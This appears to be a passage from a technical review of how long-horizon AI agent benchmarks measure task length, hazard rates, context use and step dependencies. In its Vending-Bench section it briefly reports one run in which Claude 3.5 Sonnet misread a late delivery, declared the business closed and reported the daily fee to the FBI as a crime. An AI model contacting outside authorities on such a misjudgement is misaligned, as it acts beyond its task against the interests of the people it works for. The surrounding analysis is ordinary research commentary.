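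*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) works out which within-task hazards are consistent with a curve like METR's. If the curve's slope, β, is 1 or less, which happens whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, exactly the same curve can come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards or from a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. In a Weibull model that allows tasks to differ in difficulty, the *k* within each task can be any number from β upwards. For Opus 4.6, whose β is about 0.6, this permits a falling, constant or rising hazard.

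Measuring the same curve more precisely would not distinguish the competing explanations, since they predict identical success rates at every length. Zhao also simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty and fitted a single Weibull curve to the results. The fitted *k* was 0.53, even lower than the 0.6 that Ord had found persuasive. METR's results for GPT-5 showed that tasks vary this much in practice, so the Weibull fits are weak evidence that hazards fall within a task.

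### What repeated runs can add

Running each task more than once can distinguish the two explanations. In the mixture above, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 25% of the hard one-hour tasks and 87% of the easy ones, or 56% overall. If every one-hour task had the same 72% success rate, both runs would succeed 52% of the time, because 0.72² is 0.52. The extra double successes show that the tasks differ in difficulty.

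Real agents' results vary far more from task to task than they would if every task had the same chance of success. On Toolathlon, 12.5% of the model-task pairs that Lee analysed succeeded in all three runs, 65% failed in all three, and 22.5% had mixed results. The average success rate was about 24%, and if every pair had that chance of success on each run, 54% would have mixed results. Some of this difference arises because the pairs include both strong and weak models, but bad luck on a single run doesn't explain most failures on this benchmark.

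Zhao turns this idea into a test. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice on a task of length *t* is exactly as likely as succeeding once on a task twice as long. In the mixture, for example, both probabilities are 56%. The equality holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the proportions don't change with length. More generally, succeeding twice at length *t* is as likely as succeeding once at length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*. The success rates of single and double runs are therefore enough to estimate *k*.

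The test found no statistically clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. In the original task suite, all five of the strongest models showed signs of a rising hazard. In the enlarged suite of January 2026, Zhao could test five models by comparing runs from different batches, and three of them showed signs of a rising hazard. An anonymous paper under review for the 2027 ICLR conference, which Zhao learned of later, also found rising hazards once it allowed for differences between tasks.

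The evidence for a rising hazard is still fragile. It disappeared for all ten of the strongest models in the enlarged suite when Zhao kept only tasks with timed human attempts. The test also assumes that separate runs of a task are independent, but a shared technical fault could make several runs fail together and make the task look difficult.

### Following the steps themselves

Reading success on separate tasks as a survival curve also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and repeated runs cannot remove this assumption. Zhao calls it the prefix assumption and proves that end-of-task results can almost never show that it is false. If long tasks are harder from the start, success falls more steeply with length, just as it would if the hazard rose during a task.

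Zhao tested the assumption with a chain of simple calculations. Each step multiplies the previous result by one given number and adds another. The first 24 steps of the 48-step problem are identical to the 24-step problem. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched on, got all 24 of these steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short problem, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. With slightly different settings, the model's failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the problem ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. The difference was even larger for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b between problems of 48 and 96 steps.

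Step accuracy therefore depended on the length of the whole problem, including steps the model had not yet reached. This effect differs from self-conditioning, since it appears in thinking models and doesn't require an earlier mistake. For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half.

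Because every step could be checked, Zhao could also measure the hazard within a run directly. If a problem's hazard is constant, the chance of getting through 48 steps is the square of the chance of getting through 24. In the first experiment, the success rate after 48 steps was about 50 percentage points below that square, so the hazard was higher in the second half for at least some of the problems. When Zhao gave the model the correct result at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new problem, the model's error rate returned to roughly its level on the short problems.

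These are small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a coding agent, although the method could. METR already runs every task several times. Zhao suggests that benchmarks also record whether a run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint and include some tasks in two lengths with the same beginning. This would be harder for software projects than for arithmetic, because someone would have to define what counts as correct at the checkpoint. Using the method would also require knowing whether tasks that take people longer give agents more to read at the start.

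## Context length, turn count and tool-call volume

Tokens, turns, tool calls and minutes are easier to count than steps, so benchmark papers often quote them to show how long their tasks are. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports that agents use an average of 9.8 million tokens, 239 episodes (roughly, turns) and 88.9 minutes per task across 46 command-line tasks. But usage differed widely among the 17 models tested, although all attempted the same tasks and all but one ran in the same harness.

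| Average per task | Lowest model | All models | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 120 (GLM 5.1) | 239 | 435 (Hy3) |
| Tokens | 3.6 million (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 9.8 million | 25.3 million (Hy3) |
| Minutes | 69.5 (Grok 4.20) | 88.9 | 176.1 (Hy3) |

Because the tasks are identical, the sevenfold range in tokens comes mainly from differences between the models. The average time depends mainly on the harness, which stops a run after 90 minutes. Of the runs that failed to solve their task, 79% were still in progress when time ran out. Hy3's average is so far above 90 minutes that the limit can't have applied to all its runs. With a three-hour limit, the average time on the same 46 tasks would probably have been much longer.

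### How the counts change when the task does not

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) measured how much the harness alone can change the length of a run. They adapted 15 tasks from Toolathlon, such as compiling an exam timetable from a university's course pages and emails. They ran each model under several harnesses, keeping the tasks and the amount of information in the environment fixed. The trajectory lengths below include text that the harness later removed.

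| Harness | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 191,000 tokens, 10.7% correct | 141,000 tokens, 38.7% correct |
| Summarizes old history | 1,476,000 tokens, 13.3% correct | 107,000 tokens, 36.0% correct |
| Tells the model how much of its window is left | 149,000 tokens, 4.0% correct | 617,000 tokens, 41.3% correct |
| Lets the model call tools from a program it writes | 103,000 tokens, 24.0% correct | 102,000 tokens, 49.3% correct |

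Summarizing made DeepSeek's runs almost eight times longer, because the model could continue past its 130,000-token limit, but it made GPT-5.2's runs a quarter shorter. Writing programs made both models' runs shorter and more successful. A program can go through every page of a shop's catalogue and return only the matching products, so the model doesn't have to read the rest.

Combining commands also reduces the count without reducing the work. *DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can get the software behind research papers running. Grok-4.20 issued an average of 10.4 shell commands per task, but because it chained operations together, these contained 115.3 subcommands. Across models, longer runs did not mean better results. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro took about 58 steps per task and did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex, which took 44.5.

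Even the wording of a request affects token and turn counts. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), replacing a full specification with a plain prose description of the same programming problem raised token use by 29.7% and the number of turns to success by 16.4%. A benchmark's tasks could therefore appear longer simply because its instructions were worse, even if the underlying problems were the same. The vaguer request is arguably a harder task, though, since the agent has to find out details that the specification would have included.

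Counts can also stay flat when a task grows. As Zeng and colleagues put more information into the environment, the agents' trajectories grew at first but mostly levelled off once the environment held 96,000 tokens. Beyond that point, the agents left more and more of the information unread. In one run, an agent fetched the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found none that met the criteria and stopped without checking the rest, which kept its run short.

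### UltraHorizon's trajectory volumes

The 200,000 tokens and 400 tool calls at the heaviest setting of *UltraHorizon* come from one model, GLM-4.5, in one of the benchmark's three environments. With the same harness and the largest allowance of steps, the environments differ considerably:

| What the agent has to work out | Tokens | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| The effects of letters on a grid | 67,000 | 260 |
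| The rules that transform strings of letters | 121,000 | 217 |
| How an alien organism inherits its traits | 208,000 | 433 |

The first two environments rank in opposite orders by token count and by call count. In the genetics environment, the basic harness used almost the same number of tokens but only 352 calls.

An agent's decision about when to stop matters even more. When agents could choose, GLM-4.5 made 133 calls in the genetics environment and DeepSeek-V3 made 12. DeepSeek-V3 made 71 calls when it had to carry out a fixed number of experiments, but it scored marginally better when it made only 12.

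One of the experiments changes the task while keeping the model and harness fixed. On the grid, increasing the number of hidden rules from one to five raised GLM-4.5's tool calls from 46 to 88. Its score fell from 34.4% of the available points to 5.6%, which the paper attributes to the longer horizon rather than the difficulty of the individual rules. But the model found the equivalent of about 0.3 rules per run however many rules there were. Tool calls therefore increased with the size of the task, though far less than proportionally. The result is weaker evidence about long horizons, because the model usually failed even when there was only one rule to find.

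### Total tokens and context length

When a run uses 9.8 million tokens, that total includes repeated text, because each turn re-sends the history as input. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) calculates a trajectory's token total by adding up the tokens in the model's thoughts, actions and input over all turns, so the same text can count hundreds of times. Li and colleagues' totals also include the repeated input. Dividing 9.8 million tokens by 239 episodes gives about 41,000 tokens per call, which fits easily into the context window of any recent model.

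*UltraHorizon* apparently counts each piece of text once, since its longest runs average only about 500 tokens per tool call. Its 200,000 tokens are therefore not comparable to Li and colleagues' 9.8 million. The *UltraHorizon* runs would total many millions of tokens if repeated input were included.

Context length is the amount of text the model receives in one call. People claim that more input lowers accuracy, that agents fail when the context window fills up, and that long tasks need long windows. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the other two.

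### More input and accuracy

Testing the first claim requires lengthening the input without changing the problem. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) does this by inserting irrelevant essays between the information and the question in short maths, programming and general-knowledge problems. The models also had to recite the problem, to check that they could still find it. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, matching its performance on short input, but its accuracy at solving them dropped by 24.2%.

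Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces in case the essays had distracted the model, but accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler completely, so that the model could use only the relevant text and only the distance between its parts changed. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47%. Du and colleagues suggest that training leaves models worse at handling some positions in a long input than others.

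Larger models were less affected. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly with 30,000 blank tokens. On school maths problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7 percentage points and Gemini's rose by 6. The experiment suggests that length alone can reduce accuracy, but it is weaker evidence of how much length affects current models, because all the models tested are now old.

Zeng and colleagues tested stronger models on more realistic work. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of tasks when the environment contained 8,000 tokens of information, but only 14.7% at 256,000. GPT-5.2 fell from 72% to 21.3%. The instructions stayed the same, but larger environments involved more work. In a university task, for example, more courses meant more exams to find and enter in the timetable, and more irrelevant announcements to ignore. At the longest setting, the information also exceeded Opus's window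 of 200,000 tokens, so the harness cut off the oldest text. The decline therefore reflects longer input, more work and lost information.

At least part of the decline depends on the harness. *Beyond Memory* (2026) used the same benchmark to test a harness that keeps an up-to-date record of the environment and the requirements still to be met. With this harness, the success rate was broadly stable between 96,000 and 256,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, it was 11 to 16 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. The size of this difference suggests that the extra work does not explain the whole decline.

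### Vending-Bench and the full window

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is the best-known test of whether agents fail because their memory fills up. It gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders products by email, sets prices, pays a $2 daily fee, and instructs a second agent to restock the machine and collect the cash. Each decision is simple, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which takes 5 to 10 hours and uses about 25 million tokens.

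Most of those tokens are repeated history. The harness sends the model up to the last 30,000 tokens on every call. About half of the 2,000 messages come from the model, which means about 1,000 calls, and at 25,000 tokens each they total about 25 million tokens. Doubling the history limit would nearly double that total without making the business harder to run.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that collapsed, usually after a misunderstanding about a delivery. The supplier's email gave an arrival date, the agent told the second agent to restock that morning, and the second agent reported an error because the goods came later in the day. Checking again later would have solved the problem, but in one run Sonnet treated the business as closed and reported the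 continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. In another run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text and made no real ones for about 1,300 messages, which was most of the run.

To see whether a full memory caused the failures, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model stopped selling with the average day on which its 30,000 tokens filled up. Five of the nine models illustrate the range:

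| Model | Sales stop | Memory full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Day 102 | Day 51 |
| o3-mini | Day 86 | Day 52 |
| GPT-4o | Day 65 | Day 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Day 25 | Day 111 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Day 8 | Day 32 |

The correlation across all nine models was only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input can't be the sole cause of the decline. The conclusion is sound, but the correlation is poor evidence for it, because leaving out Gemini 2.0 Pro raises the correlation to 0.81. Even the higher correlation would not show that a full memory causes failure, because a model that writes more per simulated day takes fewer days both to fill its memory and to reach the message limit.

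The dates are more convincing, because Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the model did worse with more memory. That comparison is rough because each setting had only five runs.

The memory limit was also far below the models' real context windows, which ranged from 100,000 to 2 million tokens. The experiment therefore tests what happens when old messages start to disappear, and gives little evidence of how a model performs near the limit of its actual window. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the benchmark now has newer versions. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, and in another version several agents compete with each other, each running one machine.

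### Long tasks in short windows

*Vending-Bench* is also a counterexample to the third claim, since its best runs lasted for months of simulated time with only 30,000 tokens of history. The *UltraHorizon* harness in the table above also limits the history. When the conversation approaches the model's context limit, the harness deletes everything except the standing instructions and prompts the agent to reread its own notes. GLM-4.5's genetics runs averaged 208,000 tokens, although the model could use only 128,000 at once.

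Another approach is to give parts of the task their own context. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), an agent opens a separate branch for a piece of work and later folds it back into the main history. The agent was trained on tasks needing at most 10 branches, but it opened an average of 32.6 when it had to answer 50 questions in one session. Separate questions are easy to divide into branches, however, so software with many interacting parts would be a harder test.

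A small context window can also make a run longer. Zeng and colleagues observed that models with smaller windows repeated tool calls to recover information that the harness had cut off. Claude Opus 4.5, with its 200,000-token window, averaged 433,000 tokens per trajectory under the basic harness, compared with 141,000 for GPT-5.2, whose window is twice as large. A long task needs a large window if the agent has to use a lot of text at once or can't tell in advance which details it will need later. Otherwise, the agent may only need to keep good notes.

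### Why failed runs are often longer

Several studies have found that failed runs take more steps than successful ones. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed programming runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer, depending on the harness and benchmark. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports a stronger pattern on a set of difficult search questions, where one DeepSeek agent succeeded in 97.2% of the runs that ended within 20 actions and 14.1% of those that took 61 to 100. These results don't establish that long runs cause failure, or that stopping an agent early would save money while losing few successful runs.

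Harder tasks both take longer and fail more often, so a link between run length and failure may only reflect task difficulty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) separates the two using 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. Across different tasks, every agent's failures were longer than its successes, by 14% to 112%. When different agents were compared on the same task, however, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for unsuccessful ones. Successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks where some agents succeeded and others failed.

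An invented example with two agents shows how both patterns can hold at once:

| Task | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 steps, succeeds | 20 steps, succeeds |
| Medium | 50 steps, succeeds | 40 steps, fails |
| Hard | 70 steps, fails | 60 steps, fails |

Each agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones, but on the medium task the successful run is longer than the failed one. The careful agent may simply be more capable, so this doesn't prove that extra steps help.

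Running the same agent several times on the same task removes both differences. For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each task in SWE-bench Verified. The most expensive of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and occasionally 30 times as many. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The agents reopened and re-edited files more often in the more expensive runs. A little more work seems to help, but beyond that a higher token count mostly reflects repetition.

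The eight models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 tasks they all solved as on the 100 they all failed. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens per task on the failed tasks, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Lee found that agents also retried at about the same rate in successful and failed runs, calling the same failed tool again after about 47% of errors.

The length of a failed run depends on what ends it. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that failed runs were longer than successful ones on three of four datasets. On the fourth, the harness ended an exchange as soon as the model did anything other than call a tool, and failed runs were not longer. *MobileGym* (2026), which compares agents on simulated and real phones, warns against treating the length of failed runs as evidence about the tasks. Its simulator stopped agents that were stuck in loops, while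 on the real phones many continued until they had used up their allowance. Running time has the same problem. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), failed attempts at scientific programming tasks averaged 48.5 minutes for a Qwen model and 7.7 minutes for Anthropic's Haiku.

Counts are therefore weak indicators of difficulty even on a single benchmark. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each bug would take a person to fix, and found only a modest rank correlation (Kendall's τ of 0.32). About one in nine tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 bugs that none of the 19 agents fixed, though each needed changes to at most 10 lines in one file. On a bug that needed changes to three lines, the best agent took 61 steps and edited four files, all in the wrong part of the program. The 55 tasks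 that no agent solved made up 11% of the total and used 12.4% of the compute, so high compute use would hardly have identified them.

### Costs, budgets and reference solutions

The counts are most useful for assessing cost, but the same number of tokens can cost different amounts on different models. In Li and colleagues' tests, Hy3 used the most tokens but was the cheapest model, at an estimated $3.62 per task. GPT-5.4 used fewer than half as many tokens and cost $25.77 per task.

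A trial run predicts the cost of a new task better than an estimate made without one. The models Bai and colleagues tested consistently underestimated their own token use, and their predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, one 11-cent trial run predicted spending on the same task under other instructions and settings with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without the trial.

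A budget based on counts, such as turns or tool calls, makes comparisons fair only if the unit means the same thing for every agent. A limit of ten shell commands would let Grok-4.20 perform about a hundred operations, but an agent that issues one operation per command could perform only ten. The size of the limit also affects scores. When *UltraHorizon* raised GLM-4.5's step limit in the grid environment from 25 to 150, its score peaked at 125 steps and then fell, while in the genetics environment it did best with 25. A benchmark should therefore report scores at several budgets, along with the share of runs that each limit cut off.

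To compare efficiency across tasks of different sizes, one can divide by the length of a reference solution:

Overhead = turns in a successful run / turns in the reference solution

Turn overhead is the agent's turn count divided by the reference solution's, so an agent that takes 30 turns where the reference takes 10 has an overhead of 3. The two runs have to use the same tools, or an agent that can write scripts will look efficient merely because the reference solution typed each command separately. Failed runs need separate treatment because their length depends heavily on the stopping rule. If no reference exists, the shortest successful run from many attempts is a reasonable substitute, though a better agent may later find a shorter one.

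Each count is safe for some purposes and misleading for others:

| Count | Informative | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | For checking whether the input fits, and for testing one problem at several lengths | As the length of a task whose history the harness can summarize or divide |
| Total tokens | For the cost of one model at known prices | Between models, or between papers that count repeated input differently |
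| Turns | For comparing runs of one agent in one harness, and for spotting loops | When agents combine actions, wait or give up early |
| Tool calls | For the load on outside services | When one call can run a whole program |
| Running time | For how long a user has to wait | When a time limit ended most runs, or the models ran at different speeds |

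## Dependency between steps

Two tasks can use the same number of tokens and tool calls even though one is a set of unrelated steps and the other is a sequence in which each step depends on the result of the one before. A graph of each task shows the difference. Each step is a point, and an arrow runs from one step to another if the later step depends on the earlier one's output or on a change it made, such as a file it created. The arrows can't form a loop, because then no step in the loop could come first.

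Work is the total number of steps in the graph, dependency depth is the number of steps in its longest chain, and width is the number of steps that can run at the same time. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses the average width, which is work divided by depth. In its example, an agent must find out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. The depth is three tool calls because the agent must identify Instagram's parent before it can compare the two companies, but it can look up Google without waiting for that.

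Depth also limits how much extra workers can help. If every step takes the same time, *m* workers need

time ≥ max(work / *m*, depth)

### Two tasks of twelve steps

Suppose one agent has to calculate a company's month-end bank balance for each month of a year, starting each time from the previous month's balance. Another agent has to check twelve unrelated invoices. Both have a step accuracy of 95%, and neither notices its mistakes.

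| | Twelve monthly balances | Twelve invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 12 | 12 |
| Depth | 12 | 1 |
| Width | 1 | 12 |
| Chance that every result is right | 54% | 54% |
| Average number of correct results | 8.7 | 11.4 |
| Wrong results after one mistake at step 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Least time with four workers | 12 steps | 3 steps |

Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, whether it is calculating twelve monthly balances, each from the one before, or processing twelve separate invoices. The chance of a perfect result is 0.95¹² for both tasks, so a benchmark that scores only perfect results would give them the same expected score. But an error in February's balance makes every later balance wrong, and an agent that discovers it in December has to redo eleven months, whereas an error in the second invoice affects only that invoice. Errors in the balances are easier to detect,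 because comparing December's balance with the bank statement will usually reveal a mistake in any month, while every invoice needs its own check.

Four people could share the invoices and finish in a quarter of the time, but they couldn't speed up the balances. Parallel workers can still make a chain of dependent steps more reliable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), several model calls vote on each step, and the number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the calls make mistakes independently, a majority vote among three would raise step accuracy in the example above from 95% to 99.3%, and the chance of getting all twelve balances right from 54% to 92%.

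### Dependencies in recorded runs

Most real work lies between these extremes. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) drew dependency graphs of agent sessions and found that those with less than 25,000 tokens of context averaged 7 levels deep with 1.3 calls per level, while those with more than 100,000 tokens averaged 23 levels with 2.7 calls per level. Because longer sessions were both deeper and wider, it is hard to tell whether depth or the amount of work causes more failures. The same problem affects *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), where accuracy across 24 models fell from 39% on tasks needing one or two tools to 13% on those needing five or more. The paper attributes the fall to longer dependency chains, but the longer chains also contained more work.

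*When to Use Subagents* (2026) counts a step as dependent on an earlier one if removing the earlier one would cause an error or a retry later in the run. It analysed one run from a terminal benchmark and one from a benchmark of everyday tasks. In the terminal run, later steps nearly always needed files or outputs from earlier ones, so little could be handed to other agents. The steps in the everyday task depended less on each other and were easier to divide among agents. These two runs illustrate the difference but are too few to establish it. In the paper's wider tests, adding agents generally lowered scores and used more tokens.

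Graphs of recorded runs include the agent's detours, so they don't describe only the task. *GRADE* (2026) tried to predict failure from such graphs. Its predictions from dependency features alone were worse than chance on two of six collections of runs held out from training, and on four of the six with a different statistical model.

### The November 2026 depth audit

The monthly balances have a dependency depth of 12, but an agent with a command line could compute all twelve with one short script. For an agent, the number of times it has to read an output before it can write the next command is more important. In Huang and colleagues' measure of depth, D\*, a dependency adds a turn only if it requires the model to do this.

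They checked this distinction with small artificial tasks and a limit of three turns. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash passed every run on ten independent steps and on a chain of ten steps whose instructions were all readable from the start. No model passed a chain of six steps in which the answer to each step decrypted the instructions for the next. An older DeepSeek model failed even the easy versions because it worked through them one or two turns at a time, so measuring depth with a model that doesn't combine commands will overestimate it.

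For real tasks, they estimate depth, *D*, as the smallest turn limit at which either of those two models passed. They tried limits of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns, running each model up to twice at each limit. The audit covered 734 tasks from six datasets. TMax, SETA, FACET and RST contain automatically generated tasks, while people wrote or reviewed the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and TerminalWorld-Verified. Work, *W*, is the number of lines in the reference solution, or in a passing run for TMax, which has no reference solutions.

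| Dataset | Solved / sampled | Median *W* | Median *D* | Solved tasks with *D* of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 94 / 100 | 58 | 1 | 0% |
| SETA | 91 / 100 | 25 | 1 | 2% |
| FACET | 53 / 210 | 204 | 2 | 8% |
| RST | 58 / 200 | 119 | 2 | 21% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37 / 39 | 44 | 1 | 11% |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 68 / 85 | 11 | 1 | 10% |

Automatic generation has mostly produced longer scripts. The median script is 68 lines for generated tasks and 17 for human-made ones, but a slightly smaller share of the generated tasks need five turns or more. Ordinary turn counts don't show this because a model can take more turns than a task needs. The paper that introduced TMax reports an average of 16.3 turns, but of the 170 audited tasks that took DeepSeek six to ten turns without a limit, 96 could be done in one. When limited to one turn, the model issued about as many commands but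 wrote twice as many tokens, apparently inferring what the environment contained instead of inspecting it.

Depth seems to make tasks harder. On the 105 solved human-made tasks, deeper tasks had lower published pass rates among other models, with a rank correlation of −0.31 after controlling for work. The correlation strengthened to −0.43 when Huang and colleagues kept only the tasks that DeepSeek had passed in both of its unlimited runs. It is therefore probably not explained by hard tasks looking deeper than they are because the model failed by bad luck at a limit that should have been enough. The number of turns had no clear relation to pass rates after controlling for depth. Tasks were clearly harder than the rest only if they were both above the median in work and had a depth of at least two.

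The audit gives no depth estimate for tasks that DeepSeek fails without a limit. This excludes about three quarters of the FACET and RST samples, and some of those tasks may be deep. In unlimited runs on all the sampled tasks, solved or not, the average for each dataset was only 6 to 13 turns, but an agent can also give up early on a deep task. The audit is also limited because *D* comes from a single starting state. A model that correctly guesses a default setting needs no turn to look it up, although D\*, as a worst case, would include that turn.

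### Building deeper tasks

Huang and colleagues also built 105 deeper tasks by having an agent work in real software environments. The agent carried out each part of a task before writing the instructions for it. In every part, the usual method goes wrong at a key step, and the next part needs a result that exists only after that problem is solved. In one task, the agent has to make a VPN plugin work with a newer version of a program. Copying the plugin into the new version's directory appears to succeed, but the program looks for plugins elsewhere, so the agent can confirm that the plugin works only by loading it by its full path. In later parts, the agent packages the corrected files and moves them to another location.

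Most of the tasks have six parts. To test whether each part depends on the one before it, Huang and colleagues removed key steps from the reference solutions. The checks for the part with the missing step failed in 598 of 604 cases, and the checks for the next part failed in 421 of 500. The next part therefore usually depended on the missing step, but it passed without that step in about one in six cases.

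Among the 54 tasks that DeepSeek solved, the median depth was 40 turns and the median work was 315 lines. Giving the model one part of a task at a time forces at least one turn per part, so Huang and colleagues merged the parts of 25 tasks into single instructions. They report that depth did not fall for 17 of these tasks. However, the model failed nine of the 17 within the original limit, perhaps only because a long instruction is harder to follow. The other eight are clear evidence that the depth did not come from handing out the parts separately, since the model still passed them at the original limit but at no lower one.

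The tasks also show how a small difference in the pass rate per part becomes a larger one over a whole task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the parts it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed about 74%. At those rates, they would pass all six parts in about 46% (0.88⁶) and 16% (0.74⁶) of runs. The observed figures were 47% and 16%.

### Extending tasks in depth or breadth

Wang, Bai and colleagues built HORIZON by lengthening existing tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts necessary steps into a task:

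H\*(*s*) = H\*(base) + Δ(*s*)

H\* is the fewest actions an optimal policy needs, *s* is the level of extension, and Δ grows with each level. A level typically adds one or two permission checks in operating-system tasks and may add two or three filters in database tasks. These additions increase H\*, but they don't necessarily increase depth as Huang and colleagues measure it, because an agent can often put several permission checks in one script or several filters in one query.

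Breadth extension, which they use for web and robot tasks, joins *s* independent tasks:

H\*(*s*) = H\*₁ + H\*₂ + … + H\*ₛ + ε(*s*), with ε(*s*) ≥ 0

Here ε is the coordination overhead, the extra actions needed to switch between goals, keep track of them and check that work on one has not spoiled another. If three unrelated web errands take 5, 6 and 7 actions, H\* is at least 18, but the dependency depth is no greater than that of the longest errand. Under METR's indivisibility condition, the errands would count as three short tasks.

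Wang, Bai and colleagues could argue that coordination is itself difficult, and their robot results partly support this. Success for the GPT-5 models fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% at the three longer levels. If the four levels contained one to four equally hard, independent subtasks, success at the last level should have been about 74%. The actual rate was far lower, so something about combining the subtasks made them much harder.

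But the robot subtasks weren't fully independent, because the objects shared a workspace and stacking two cubes could knock over a cylinder needed later. Nobody could trivially split such work, so METR's condition would not exclude it. The agent also had to write its whole plan before the simulator executed any of it, so it could not use the result of one subtask to adjust the next. That restriction may have caused part of the decline.

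The reply is weaker for unrelated web errands, which a harness could simply send one at a time. One could measure the difficulty of combining them by giving the same agent the errands separately and together:

Coordination loss = (product of the separate success rates) − (success rate on the combined task)

If an agent completes each of three independent errands 90% of the time, it should complete all three 73% of the time. A combined success rate of 50% would therefore be a loss of 23 percentage points. HORIZON comes close to measuring this loss. Its web tasks combine tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run, and success still collapsed after very few extensions. The loss is probably real, although selecting tasks this way also includes some that the model passed by luck. It comes from handling several goals at once, and a benchmark should report it separately from any effect of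 longer chains.

### SkillHorizon

Business workflows combine chains with shared resources and changing information. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, generate such workflows from skills, which are written procedures that sometimes come with scripts. A generator applies a skill to particular objects, such as one supplier's invoices, and connects the resulting pieces of work in three ways:

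- **Inputs and outputs.** A later piece of work uses an earlier result, or combines several.
- **Shared resources.** Repairs compete for the same crews and spare parts.
- **State updates.** A correction to a financial source invalidates the totals calculated from it and the accounts that used those totals.

The benchmark has 1,050 tasks in seven simulated business environments. Liu and colleagues measure a task's size by having a rule-based program complete it, then counting the tokens in each of the program's tool calls and results once. They sort the tasks into five size bands of 210 tasks each, with upper limits from 64K to 1M tokens. A local goal is one piece of the work, such as a published page. To succeed at a task, an agent must meet every local goal and pass all the final checks.

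| Model | Task success, 64K | Task success, 256K | Task success, 1M | Local goals met, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0% | 74.8% | 52.4% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.9% | 45.2% | 22.9% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 43.8% | 26.2% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.6% | 44.3% | 8.1% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.4% | 10.5% | 1.9% | 34.1% |

Averaged over the models, agents met 90.4% of local goals in the smallest band and 46.8% in the largest. Liu and colleagues emphasize that agents often made substantial local progress without completing the task. Among runs that met at least 90% of their local goals, task success fell from 95.3% at 64K to 71.6% at 1M. But only 11 of the 5,250 runs met every local goal and still failed. Most of the gap between local progress and task success therefore came from a few unmet goals, which are more likely when a task has hundreds of goals,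 rather than from finished parts that failed to fit together.

The social-media environment provides more direct evidence of trouble with dependencies. Agents ran the supplied scripts successfully and submitted the results, but a later operation rejected some of them, usually because the results relied on the wrong earlier posts or outdated audience figures. The average rejection rate rose from 3.4% at 64K to 16.5% at 1M. Across all seven environments, work passed its first check 77.2% of the time when the harness had already removed a needed earlier result from the context, compared with 84.5% when the result was still there.

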